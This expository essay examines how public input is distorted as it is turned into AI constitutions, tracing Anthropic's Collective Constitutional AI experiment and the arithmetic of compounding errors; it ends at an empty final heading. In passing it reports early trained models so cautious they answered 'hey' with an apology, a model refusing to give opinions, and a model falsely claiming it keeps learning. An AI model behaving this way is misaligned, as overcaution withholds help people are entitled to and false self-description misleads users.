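# How errors build up when public values are turned into AI rules in several steps

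## How does public opinion become a rule for an AI system, and what counts as a distortion?

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write documents that set out how the models should behave. A few have asked members of the public what these documents should contain. To turn public opinion into rules, someone recruits participants, asks them questions, condenses their answers, picks some of the material and rewrites it in a form that suits a model. This sequence is an *elicitation chain*, and the people or software at each step can change what the public said.

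The usual reason for consulting the public is that people disagree about how a model should behave, and a small group of employees would otherwise decide for everyone. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles from about 1,000 US adults, starting from the view that developers should not decide alone. OpenAI gave much the same reason in *Collective alignment* (2025), after surveying a similar number of people in 19 countries, and noted that a model's default behaviour matters even where users can customise it.

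Consultation of this kind is still unusual. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on the document it published in January 2026 about how its AI, Claude, should behave. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's later talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Neither the experts nor the scholars and clergy are a sample of the public. Frazier (2026) has proposed a standing council of randomly selected citizens for such consultation.

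### The documents and the training

An AI *constitution* is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a model. Anthropic's first constitution was such a list, but the January 2026 version is closer to a long essay, because Anthropic came to believe that a model generalises better from reasons than from bare instructions. OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply until a user or a business customer asks for something else. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

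*Constitutional AI*, a method published by Anthropic researchers in 2022, turns such principles into behaviour. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. The model then produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge picks one from each pair according to a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to train the model to give the kind of answer the judge picks. No human compares the answers in this part of the training, so the judge's choices depend heavily on how the principle is worded.

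### The steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A population, such as US adults | A list of participants | Organisers set quotas and filters; people accept or decline |
| Questions | The topics the developer cares about | Questions, example statements or sample AI answers | Organisers |
| Discussion | Participants' first opinions | Revised opinions and new proposals | Participants, within a format that organisers or software impose |
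| Summary | Transcripts and written comments | A shorter text or a set of statements | A language model or an analyst |
| Grouping | Votes or statements | Camps of people who vote alike, or bundles of similar statements | An algorithm or analysts; analysts choose the settings |
| Selection | Candidate statements with their scores | A shortlist | A scoring rule and a cut-off, both of the organisers' choosing |
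| Drafting | The shortlist | Rules in a form the model can use | Researchers or a model, then the company's reviewers |
| Training or prompting | The written rules | The model's behaviour | The training method, or the model's reading of rules in its instructions |

Consider an invented participant, Dana, who holds that "the AI should tell me when it is guessing".

Dana's opinion counts only if someone recruits her. OpenAI required participants to be able to read English. Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without that filter had drawn spam. If Dana had not thought about chatbots until last week, her opinion would not have been collected.

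Suppose Dana, who wants an AI to label its guesses, gets to take part. OpenAI showed each participant four ready-made answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking with reasons. Her wish would come through most clearly if one of those answers happened to label a guess. On Polis, an online platform where participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's, she could submit her wish as a statement. But organisers usually add *seed statements* before voting opens, and one that Huang and colleagues wrote was "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." Dana might vote for that, feel that she had made her point, and add nothing, even though the statement forbids guesses that she would accept if they were labelled.

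In a discussion, another participant might complain that a chatbot is unreadable if it hedges every sentence. Dana thinks it over and narrows her request to ask that the AI tell her when it is guessing about medicine or money.

A language model then condenses the conversation. The summary "Participants valued honesty" would be accurate but would leave out Dana's request entirely. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed projects that use language models for such tasks. In one project, a chatbot interviews a participant and reduces the whole conversation to a few values, which Lazar and Manuali call "very lossy compression".

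Grouping could distort Dana's statement by bundling it with others that differ in meaning. Huang and colleagues bundled statements by hand. Among those about honesty, they kept separate entries for giving information only with high confidence, saying that the AI lacks definite answers, and admitting flaws. Dana's sentence resembles all three but doesn't match any of them. An analyst who bundled it with the entry on high confidence would turn a request for labels into a ban on guessing.

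Selection tends to favour vague statements. One common score, *group-aware consensus*, is the product of the estimated agreement rates in all opinion groups. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another support Dana's statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. "The AI should be honest", with 95 per cent support in both groups, scores about 0.90. Any cut-off between those two scores would exclude Dana's statement, even though it gives the AI a more specific instruction.

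If Dana's statement survives, drafters have to fit it to the document. For Constitutional AI, it might become "Choose the response that most clearly tells the user when it is guessing". This template turns a duty into a comparison, so one candidate answer still wins even when both present a guess as fact. Drafters of a Model Spec would have to decide whether to make it a hard rule or a default, and how easily a user could switch it off.

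The last step is the model itself. Huang and colleagues asked the model they had trained on public input whether it agreed with its principle about high confidence. It replied that accuracy was a high priority, but that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency. Dana wanted the model to qualify information in just that way. One reply is weak evidence of how a model behaves across thousands of conversations, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its principles. But gaps between the text and a model's behaviour are normal. OpenAI gives several causes, including training that lags behind the latest text and models that generalise in unintended ways.

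Few real chains run through all eight steps in this order. Huang and colleagues held no discussion between participants, and they bundled similar statements after selection. OpenAI also skipped discussion, and its participants never voted on rules. Instead, either a reasoning model or a researcher compared people's rankings with the Spec and inferred rules that would close the gaps. The company then decided through internal review what to adopt.

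Other chains return results to the participants. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes online deliberation as a loop in which participants propose ideas, vote on them, see an overview of the results and propose more. Lazar and Manuali describe a project on the discussion platform Remesh in which participants commented on draft policies and later voted on the revised ones. A loop gives Dana a chance to notice that her point is missing and raise it again, whereas in a one-way chain the people who draft the rules may never learn that she made it.

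### A distortion needs a target

Only some of the changes to Dana's opinion were faults. The *target* is what the organisers want the chain to report. A *distortion* is a difference between a step's output and the target that no participant chose and no stated rule of the process justifies.

The clause about stated rules means that some changes don't count as distortions. Huang and colleagues, for example, removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because a change to the constitution could not give the chatbot that ability. They had fixed their moderation criteria in advance, and anyone could inspect them. This exemption is generous to organisers, since a company could excuse almost any change by announcing that it "may edit submissions". It is useful only if the rule is specific enough for an outsider to predict which changes it will lead to.

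(Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has a separate term, *metric distortion*: the worst-case ratio between the total cost of the option a voting rule picks and that of the best option. It grades voting rules. Distortion in the everyday sense can enter at any step, whether or not anyone votes.)

Organisers have at least three targets to choose from. The simplest is raw opinion, meaning what a defined population thinks now. Huang and colleagues aimed for something close to this. They wanted the model's behaviour to be consistent with a public's preferences, and they took those preferences as people expressed them. A second survey can check raw opinion, but many people have no settled view on a question they have just encountered.

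Considered opinion is what people think after they have had information and time to argue. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) borrows from Thomas Hobbes and treats a person's will as their final deliberate judgment about the future they prefer. On this view, Dana's narrower request about medicine and money is the correct reading of her, and a report that quoted her first sentence would be wrong. If the aim is to report raw opinion, however, organisers who present her later view as what the public currently thinks are misreporting the public, because Dana chose to change her mind after a discussion that the wider population never heard.

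Neither target specifies what to do when people still disagree. Konya and colleagues accept that someone must combine many wills into one decision, but take no firm position on how. Fair compromise is one approach. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Lazar and Manuali also think that competing interests need fair and transparent procedures, and they warn against letting language models replace these procedures.

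Suppose half the participants want every guess labelled and the other half find labels maddening. A compromise might be to label only medical and financial answers and let users turn the labels off. Perhaps nobody proposed that. It would be badly wrong as a report of raw opinion, but it could be what a chain aiming at compromise should produce. Checking this requires some prior agreement on what "fair" means, which people also dispute.

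Organisers who never declare a target can defend nearly any outcome by changing targets afterwards. The target can be hard to identify even when the organiser gives a candid account, as with OpenAI's survey. The survey recorded raw opinion, in the form of individual preferences on specific prompts. Reviewers then weighed those preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and risks that no participant had reason to consider, such as mass manipulation. Turning down a proposal and giving the reason is a decision, not a distortion. The company would distort public opinion if it then described the resulting text as what the public had asked for.

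### Four kinds of distortion

Loss is a distortion in which something in the target is missing from the output. When OpenAI compared its two ways of inferring rules, a researcher who read the responses to one conversation concluded that participants would want the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. Loss is hard to detect from the final list of rules because the list doesn't show which rules were left out.

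A shift keeps the topic but changes the meaning. Dana's view allowed a guess if it was labelled, but the resulting rule forbade guessing. Both versions would pass a quick check for whether the rules "cover uncertainty". Shifts can be small. The seed statement about confidence said "never", but it entered the final constitution as an instruction to choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity.

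The same statement shows why addition, meaning content that did not come from the public, needs careful judgement. The organisers wrote the statement, and participants then supported it strongly enough in the vote for it to survive selection. It is a sound record of what participants would accept, but an addition if treated as a record of what they thought of unprompted. Huang and colleagues considered it unlikely that their 21 seed statements made a material difference, because the list grew to 275. That is a reasonable argument about the constitution as a whole, but it does not help with this principle. An AI summary that had Dana asking for links to sources, which she never mentioned, would be a clearer case of addition.

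False certainty means attaching too much confidence to content that may itself be accurate. On large platforms nobody votes on everything. Grossi represents the votes as a table with a row for each participant and a column for each idea. Many cells are unknown, so any overall picture relies on estimates. Say 1,000 people take part, the software shows Dana's statement to 40 of them at random, and 30 agree. The best estimate of support is 75 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The numbered principle based on that statement includes neither the margin of error nor the fact that ten people did not agree. Wording can also create false certainty. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not taken its final proposals back to participants, so it might have misread what they meant. The text of a rule has no place for that caveat, and whoever trains a model on the rule will treat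 it as settled.

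## What happened to the public's input in Anthropic's 2023 experiment?

Collective Constitutional AI, the source of several examples above, is documented in enough detail for an outsider to trace individual sentences from the web form to the trained model. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to give the public more say over AI. Huang and colleagues published the seed statements, a table of merged statements, some of the rejected statements, and both the "Public" constitution and the Anthropic-written one they compared it with.

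| Stage | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | US adults | 1,002 participants familiar with generative AI |
| Seeding | Anthropic's constitution and the organisers' own ideas | 21 statements, 7 of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution |
| Submission and voting | The seeds and participants' own statements | 1,127 statements (as published) and 38,252 votes |
| Moderation | All submitted statements | 275 statements |
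| Selection | 275 statements with their scores | The top-scoring statements, containing 95 ideas |
| Merging and rewording | 95 ideas | 75 principles, mostly beginning "Choose the response that" |
| Training | 75 principles and Anthropic's existing prompts | One model |

### Counting people and statements

The sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues assumed that admitting only people who already followed generative AI would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a person can hear of ChatGPT with far less interest in AI than it takes to have recently read about it and discussed it, so this figure is little help in judging how unusual the participants were.

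After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. But that many votes from 1,002 people would average 38 each, and the average is 34 only if 1,127 people voted. So 1,127 may be the number of voters, mislabelled as the number of statements. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that only about 16 per cent of participants wrote any statements. Writing them was optional in Anthropic's experiment too, so an average of more than one per person would be very unusual.

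If the public wrote 1,127 statements, moderators removed about three-quarters of them, which would be the largest loss at any step. If 1,127 is the number of people, these figures do not show how many statements the moderators removed.

The published chart of the two opinion groups has a similar discrepancy. It shows groups of 708 and 386 people, or 1,094 in total, although there were only 1,002 participants. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues explained in a caption in their first account that the chart used raw data from before they removed invalid participants. The later paper reprinted the numbers without that explanation. Polis also generally leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its groups, according to Gelauff. These two exclusions could explain why there were 1,127 voters, 1,094 people in groups and 1,002 valid participants. That is a guess, but a recount could settle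 it, since the team released the data from before and after the cleaning.

### Moderating and merging

CIP alone moderated the public's statements. It removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, and rewrote others so it could keep them. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

At least one statement about an ability got past the moderators and became a principle favouring the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the Public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution replied that it did not learn from new experiences, which is more accurate for a model whose training has finished. The Public model's false claim apparently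 came from a participant's wish for AI to have this ability, and would have been hard to foresee from the original statement. However, this is a single exchange, and the researchers had chosen their prompts to bring out differences between the models.

Three people then separately merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. Ten statements about objectivity became four principles. Two of the ten said the AI should be balanced on political disagreements, and a third said it should present all sides of "a situation". The principle that combined these three kept the third statement's broader scope and dropped the mention of politics, so a request about political balance now applied to chemistry as well.

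Merging duplicate statements also removed evidence of how much people cared about a topic, since repetition can mean that many people care about it. Huang and colleagues merged them because Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so two people may submit the same idea without knowing it, and counting both would give that idea extra weight. The team acknowledged that keeping duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and they were not sure they had made the right choice.

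Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, while the public's lost much of its original emphasis. Some form of the word "harm" appears in 19 of Anthropic's 58 principles, compared with 5 of the public's 75. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each comparison, so a repeated idea influences more of the training.

### How Anthropic's document got back in

One of Anthropic's principles was "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." The organisers turned it into a seed statement, participants approved it, and the researchers put it back into the standard form. It entered the Public constitution in Anthropic's exact words.

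Nine of the 21 seeds, including five of the seven from Anthropic's constitution, reappear among the 75 public principles, alone or merged with similar statements. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds mattered little because other statements far outnumbered them and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Gelauff's figures give this view some support. The median organiser writes 23 seeds, which make up about 18 per cent of the final statements, whereas the seeds here made up under 8 per cent. Participants in Gelauff's conversations also agreed with seeds less often than with each other's statements.

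The organisers added seed statements to change what people wrote. In pilots without them, participants were confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Seeds that teach people the right format may also suggest what to say, and only a second run with different seeds could show how much.

Anthropic's seeds probably did well because most of them were uncontroversial. The organisers had tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, and none of those eight survived, while nine of the other 13 did. The two Anthropic-inspired seeds that failed, on conspiracy theories and non-Western perspectives, were both among the eight. (A different statement about conspiracy theories got through.)

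The seeds also affected how the organisers described public opinion. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports an overlap of roughly 50 per cent in concepts and values between the two constitutions. Its first example is a principle about human rights to freedom and equality, which the organisers had adapted from Anthropic's document. To illustrate disagreement, Huang and colleagues quote two conflicting "public statements", one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty. Members of the public voted on both statements but wrote neither, since both are word-for-word seeds.

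This explains only a small part of the overlap. If half of the 75 principles overlap with Anthropic's, removing the five Anthropic-inspired seeds would lower the share only to about 46 per cent. Many people want the same broad things from an AI as Anthropic does.

The cut-off was a second point where errors could enter. Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which scores statements higher when both opinion groups agree with them. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723. The number of ideas taken from the public therefore depended on how many Anthropic's own constitution contained.

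The researchers had not adapted the training method to other kinds of constitution, so a document of similar length and density seemed less likely to fail. It also made the two models easier to compare. They added that no "true" cut-off existed, which is fair, but the median score was 0.70, so the cut-off fell in the middle of the list, where a small change could move statements in or out. They mention that they could have avoided a cut-off by keeping every statement and using those with higher scores more often in training.

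Any cut-off on this score removes the questions that divide people. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggested that public participation could transcend partisan divides. However, they measured polarisation after moderation, and agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, about 82 per cent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and printing minority versions beside the main text. The Public constitution has no such labels, so readers cannot tell that participants split over liberty and the common good.

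The researchers also worded the principles like those in Anthropic's own constitution. They considered leaving each statement intact and asking the AI judge which response was most consistent with it. This would have required less editing, but they preferred the style of a constitution they knew had worked.

Finally, they trained both models with the same prompts, which Anthropic had assembled to provoke harmful answers. Suppose the prompt is "How do I pick a lock?" and the judge must choose the response that is more accessible to people with disabilities. Neither response may be relevant to accessibility, so the choice is of little use for training. This problem was most likely to affect principles that were new in the Public constitution. Huang and colleagues called keeping the prompts unchanged "likely a mistake", which they noticed too late to correct. But using the same prompts also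 helped keep the comparison clean, since new prompts would have been a second difference between the models.

The team also decided how to weight the training data, which neither constitution covered and the participants had no say in. The first models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the data on harmlessness. Each constitution influenced its model through that data, so the fix presumably weakened the influence of both.

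### What the trained models did

The two models were about equally capable. The Public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of language understanding and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 72.4 and 85.2 for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Human raters found them similarly helpful. On harmlessness, the paper reports a barely significant advantage of 22 Elo points for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which means it would win about 53 comparisons in 100.

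The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, with some of the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle about disability may explain the reduction for disability. No principle mentions physical appearance, so a similar explanation doesn't work for that reduction.

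OpinionQA is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles resembled the public less on this benchmark, scoring 2 to 3 points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

Huang and colleagues believe that the principles about impartiality made the model refuse more often to give opinions, and a refusal looks unlike a human answer. If they are right, the effect built up over several steps, each a reasonable reading of the one before. Participants asked for an unbiased AI. The researchers merged these requests into broad principles and reworded them as comparisons, such as "as unbiased and objective as possible". An AI judge could satisfy such a principle by picking whichever response offered no opinion, and the model would then learn to offer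 none.

It may not be a distortion, though, because OpinionQA measures how closely a model's answers match people's opinions, while the experiment was meant to produce behaviour that people wanted. Someone who wants a chatbot to stay out of politics has no reason to want it to answer a political survey as they would.

A habit of withholding judgement could also explain the experiment's greatest benefit, the good result on BBQ, where the right answer to an under-specified question is that one cannot tell. This is speculation, and some of the Public model's other answers complicate it. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model took no position. Huang and colleagues reconcile this answer with the Public model's habit of withholding judgement by arguing that objectivity favours answering factual questions and declining subjective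 ones.

The experiment cannot show whether the impartiality principles were responsible. The two constitutions differed in content, length, repetition and tone, and the researchers did not train a third model on the Public constitution without its impartiality principles. They also did not report OpinionQA scores with refusals left out, which would have been an easier check. They compared only one trained model per constitution, so the experiment did not measure how much two models trained on the same text would differ by chance.

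The same limits apply to the chain as a whole. Because the team changed only the constitution, the comparison gives some evidence about the effect of replacing one finished document with the other. It cannot show how much of that effect came from the seeds, the moderation, the cut-off, the merging or the rewording. Nobody repeated any of these steps with other people or other settings, so the experiment gives no estimate of variance. It cannot establish bias either, because the researchers never asked the participants whether they recognised their views in the 75 principles.

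### After the experiment

CIP's *Community Models* describes an open-source version that CIP built later. Groups still write and vote on statements in Polis, and group-aware consensus still decides which statements are kept. For each question from a user, the model consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. Because this involves no training, it avoids the problem of unsuitable training prompts. It also means a community doesn't need a developer's help, which matters because Huang and colleagues doubted that they could have trained their models without the people who invented the method.

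CIP describes trials with journalists in Sri Lanka, digital influencers in Nigeria and people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted the AI to recommend legal advice before contact with a parole officer, a need that CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed. All three groups finished a constitution, but few members kept using the chatbots. CIP also found that people readily agree on values such as fairness but find it much harder to say what an AI should do differently.

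*C3AI* (2025), which presents a framework for writing and testing constitutions, collected 495 possible principles and then dropped the Public constitution because researchers had modified what the public wrote. It returned to the participants' statements and kept the 20 with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

Anthropic has not published another constitution drafted this way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the wider field, found clear evidence that major AI companies had explored democratic methods, but little sign that they had meaningfully adopted them.

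## When do errors from successive steps add up, multiply or cancel?

Errors at each step of Anthropic's experiment can reinforce one another, offset one another or fade in later steps, so even a full list of them would not show how far the finished constitution differs from public opinion. How they combine is mostly simple arithmetic. The worked examples use invented numbers for illustration, and the text names the study wherever a result was measured.

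### Following one error down the chain

Each step can be treated as a function, a rule that turns an input into an output. Each step after the first works on the output of the one before it, so if x is what the public thinks, four steps produce f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))). In practice, each step also departs a little from what it should do, and that departure is the step's own error, e.

Later steps can enlarge or shrink an error that reaches them. A step's *sensitivity*, s, is how far its output moves when its input moves by one unit. For small errors, the final error of the chain is roughly

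e₁s₂s₃s₄ + e₂s₃s₄ + e₃s₄ + e₄

Suppose a three-step chain estimates what percentage of people want an AI to label its guesses. Recruitment overstates the figure by 4 points. The summary understates it by 2 points and passes on half of any change in its input (a sensitivity of 0.5). The scoring step overstates it by 3 points and has a sensitivity of 1.5. The final error is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 + 3 = 3 points, whereas adding the three errors would give 5 points.

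Laboratories use the same reasoning to combine the uncertainties of their instruments, and JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty. Survey researchers use a similar approach called total survey error. Nobody can write a formula for how a language model summarises a discussion, but the guide also allows sensitivities to be found experimentally, by changing one input, holding the others fixed and measuring how much the result changes.

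Guessing the sensitivities from a step's position is risky. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted wrong numbers in a small model's step-by-step solutions to maths problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps cut accuracy by about 52 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for one in the second step. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected hardware-style faults while models were generating text and found that the models recovered less often from early faults. The two results are compatible, since a late mistake leaves no time for correction and an early one can set the direction of everything after it. But together they rule out any general advice to focus on protecting either the early steps or the late ones.

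### Bias, variance and a shared instrument

Bias is error that keeps its direction when someone repeats the process. Variance is the spread of results between repetitions, and its square root is the standard deviation. The two combine in one formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a chain overstates support for labelling by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25, so a typical error is about 5 points. Averaging the results of nine independent runs would cut the standard deviation to 1 point but leave the 4-point bias unchanged. The mean squared error would then be 16 + 1 = 17 and the typical error about 4.1 points, less than a fifth smaller than for a single run.

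Biases at different steps add up, each weighted by how strongly that step affects the final result, so biases in opposite directions can cancel. If recruitment overstates support by 4 points and the summary understates it by 4, the chain gives the right answer on average. An organiser who then fixes only the recruitment makes the final result worse, because the summary still understates support.

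How random errors combine depends on whether the steps tend to err in the same direction. For example, suppose four steps each have a standard deviation of 3 points and a sensitivity of 1. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they always go the same way, and the combined standard deviation is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of steps, it is about 9.5 points.

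Errors from different steps are correlated when they share a cause. In an example from JCGM, a technician calibrates ten resistors against the same reference resistor, then connects them in series. Any error in the reference affects all ten alike, so the uncertainty of the total resistance is 1 ohm. Treating the ten calibrations as independent would give 0.32 ohms, about a third of the correct value.

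Like the shared reference resistor, a language model that handles several steps of an elicitation chain can introduce the same error at each one. Suppose a model reads polite requests as weak preferences. If Dana asked politely, the model could give her request too little weight when it summarises the discussion, again when it groups the statements, and again when it drafts the rules. Asking the same model to check its own summary might not help, because it could underrate her request again.

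Different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a different model for each step. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set of questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve.

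*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a still stronger pattern in legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Weaker models in the vote could explain some of that shortfall, but not why the wrong answers matched. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) presents a more favourable view of voting, arguing that errors at important decisions vary from one sample to the next. Repeated sampling can average out errors that vary in this way, but not a misconception that appears in every sample.

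A third result comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method inflates these figures because it scores every model against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" and "60 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so some of the similarity between the models is probably real.

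Questions of law and fact have right answers, but much of the work in an elicitation chain is a matter of taste, such as choosing which of two statements reads better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. Every model picked GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 per cent of the time, while human judges picked them 36 per cent of the time. The models showed almost no extra preference for their own text. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain, and the design would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) supports this result, attributing about 90 per cent of the self-preference measured in reruns of four earlier studies to judges' uncertainty over hard cases.

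If other models share this preference, Dana's clumsy sentence would be at a disadvantage against a polished AI paraphrase, whichever company's model chose between them. But the five models are now several generations old, and results for product descriptions may not apply to policy statements.

All these studies compare different models on the same task. None measured whether one model's errors in summarising go in the same direction as its errors in grouping or drafting, which matters more for a chain of steps. It is reasonable to suspect that errors at different steps are correlated, and anyone who assumes they are independent should have to justify that.

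### When losses multiply

Errors in percentage points add up, but when successive steps lose some of people's input, the fractions they keep multiply, because each step can keep only part of what the previous step left.

Suppose 20 per cent of participants want guesses labelled, which gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25. A summary keeps 40 per cent of this minority's comments and 50 per cent of everyone else's. Its *retention ratio*, the minority's rate divided by everyone else's, is 0.8. The minority's odds fall to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, a share of 16.7 per cent.

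Four steps with the same ratio reduce the odds to 0.25 × 0.8⁴ = 0.102, or a share of 9.3 per cent. The minority has lost more than half of its share, although no single step had a large effect. If one of the four steps instead raises the minority's odds, with a ratio of 1.25, the final odds are 0.25 × 0.8³ × 1.25 = 0.16 and the share is 13.8 per cent. Two of the original steps would leave the same share, because a ratio of 1.25 exactly cancels one ratio of 0.8.

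The ratio measures only relative loss. A step that threw away nine-tenths of everybody's comments would have a perfect ratio of 1.

The order of the steps makes no difference to the product. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company that has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, interviews 20 people and hires 2. If the company triples minority applicants' chance of an interview relative to the majority's, then cuts minority interviewees' relative chance of being hired to a third, the two changes cancel, and the expected number of minority hires is 0.2, the same as if the company had treated everyone alike. Swapping the order of the two changes gives the same expected result.

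In practice the reverse order is worse, because the expected number of minority interviewees is then only 0.71. If each applicant's chances are independent, the company would interview no minority applicants about 48 per cent of the time, and favouring the minority at the hiring stage would then have no effect. Bower and colleagues warn that a second stage cannot always make up for an unfair first one. The danger is greater still for a view that rests on a single statement, as Dana's does.

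Multiplying the ratios also assumes that what happens to one opinion doesn't depend on which others are still present. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show that without this assumption, a process with just two stages, each fair when judged alone, can be arbitrarily unfair as a whole, and that simple audits fail to reveal it. Suppose two statements are equally popular. Grouping puts Dana's in a bundle with a slightly more popular one, and puts the other in a bundle of less popular ones. Selection then takes the most popular statement from each bundle. Both steps follow sensible rules, but Dana's statement is dropped and the equally popular one is kept.

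Social choice theory has exact results for some two-step processes. *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* (2021) considers elections in which each district picks an option and a second vote chooses among the districts' picks. If the first rule has a metric distortion of at most α and the second of at most β, the combined distortion is at most α + β + αβ, which has both additive and multiplicative parts. Two rules with a distortion of 3 each give a bound of 15. Even two perfect rules, each with a distortion of 1, give a bound of 3, so the winner's total distance from people's preferences could be up to three times that of the best option. Splitting the vote causes this loss because the districts pass on only their winners, not how people felt about the other options.

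*Generative Social Choice* (2025) analyses a process in which errors add up. A language model writes candidate statements and estimates how far each participant would agree with them. The process guarantees that the final list of statements represents people fairly, but this guarantee weakens by 2β + δ if the estimates are off by at most β and the written statements fall short of the best available by at most δ. An estimation error of 0.05 and a writing error of 0.10 would weaken it by 0.20. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss when the model's answers are this imperfect. In the earlier formula's terms, estimation has a sensitivity of 2 and writing a sensitivity of 1.

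Both results describe the worst case, and a typical run could do much better.

Whether losses seem to add or multiply also depends partly on the scale, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Each of the four steps cuts the minority's odds by the same factor, but its share falls by 3.3, 2.9, 2.4 and then 2.1 percentage points. An analyst who plotted only the share might wrongly conclude that the harm was shrinking.

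### Cut-offs

Suppose a rule also drops any view held by less than 10 per cent of what remains after each step. With a retention ratio of 0.8, the minority's share is 11.3 per cent after three steps, so its view survives. The fourth step would otherwise lower that share by only 2 points, to 9.3 per cent, but this is below the threshold, so the rule removes the view entirely.

The order of the steps also starts to matter. Adding a fifth step with a ratio of 1.25 at the start of the chain leaves the minority at 11.3 per cent. Adding it at the end has no effect, because the minority has already disappeared.

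A cut-off can also remove errors. Anthropic's experiment used a cut-off of about 0.723. If errors in the estimated scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, a statement with a true score of 0.90 would almost always qualify, and any error in its score would disappear because the list of principles doesn't include the scores. A statement with a true score of 0.75 would be excluded about 18 per cent of the time.

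A cut-off has zero sensitivity to small errors in most statements' scores, but very high sensitivity to errors in scores close to the line. The formula for small errors doesn't work near the line, because it assumes that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. The number of statements near the line is a better guide to the damage than the average error in their scores.

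### What later steps cannot recover

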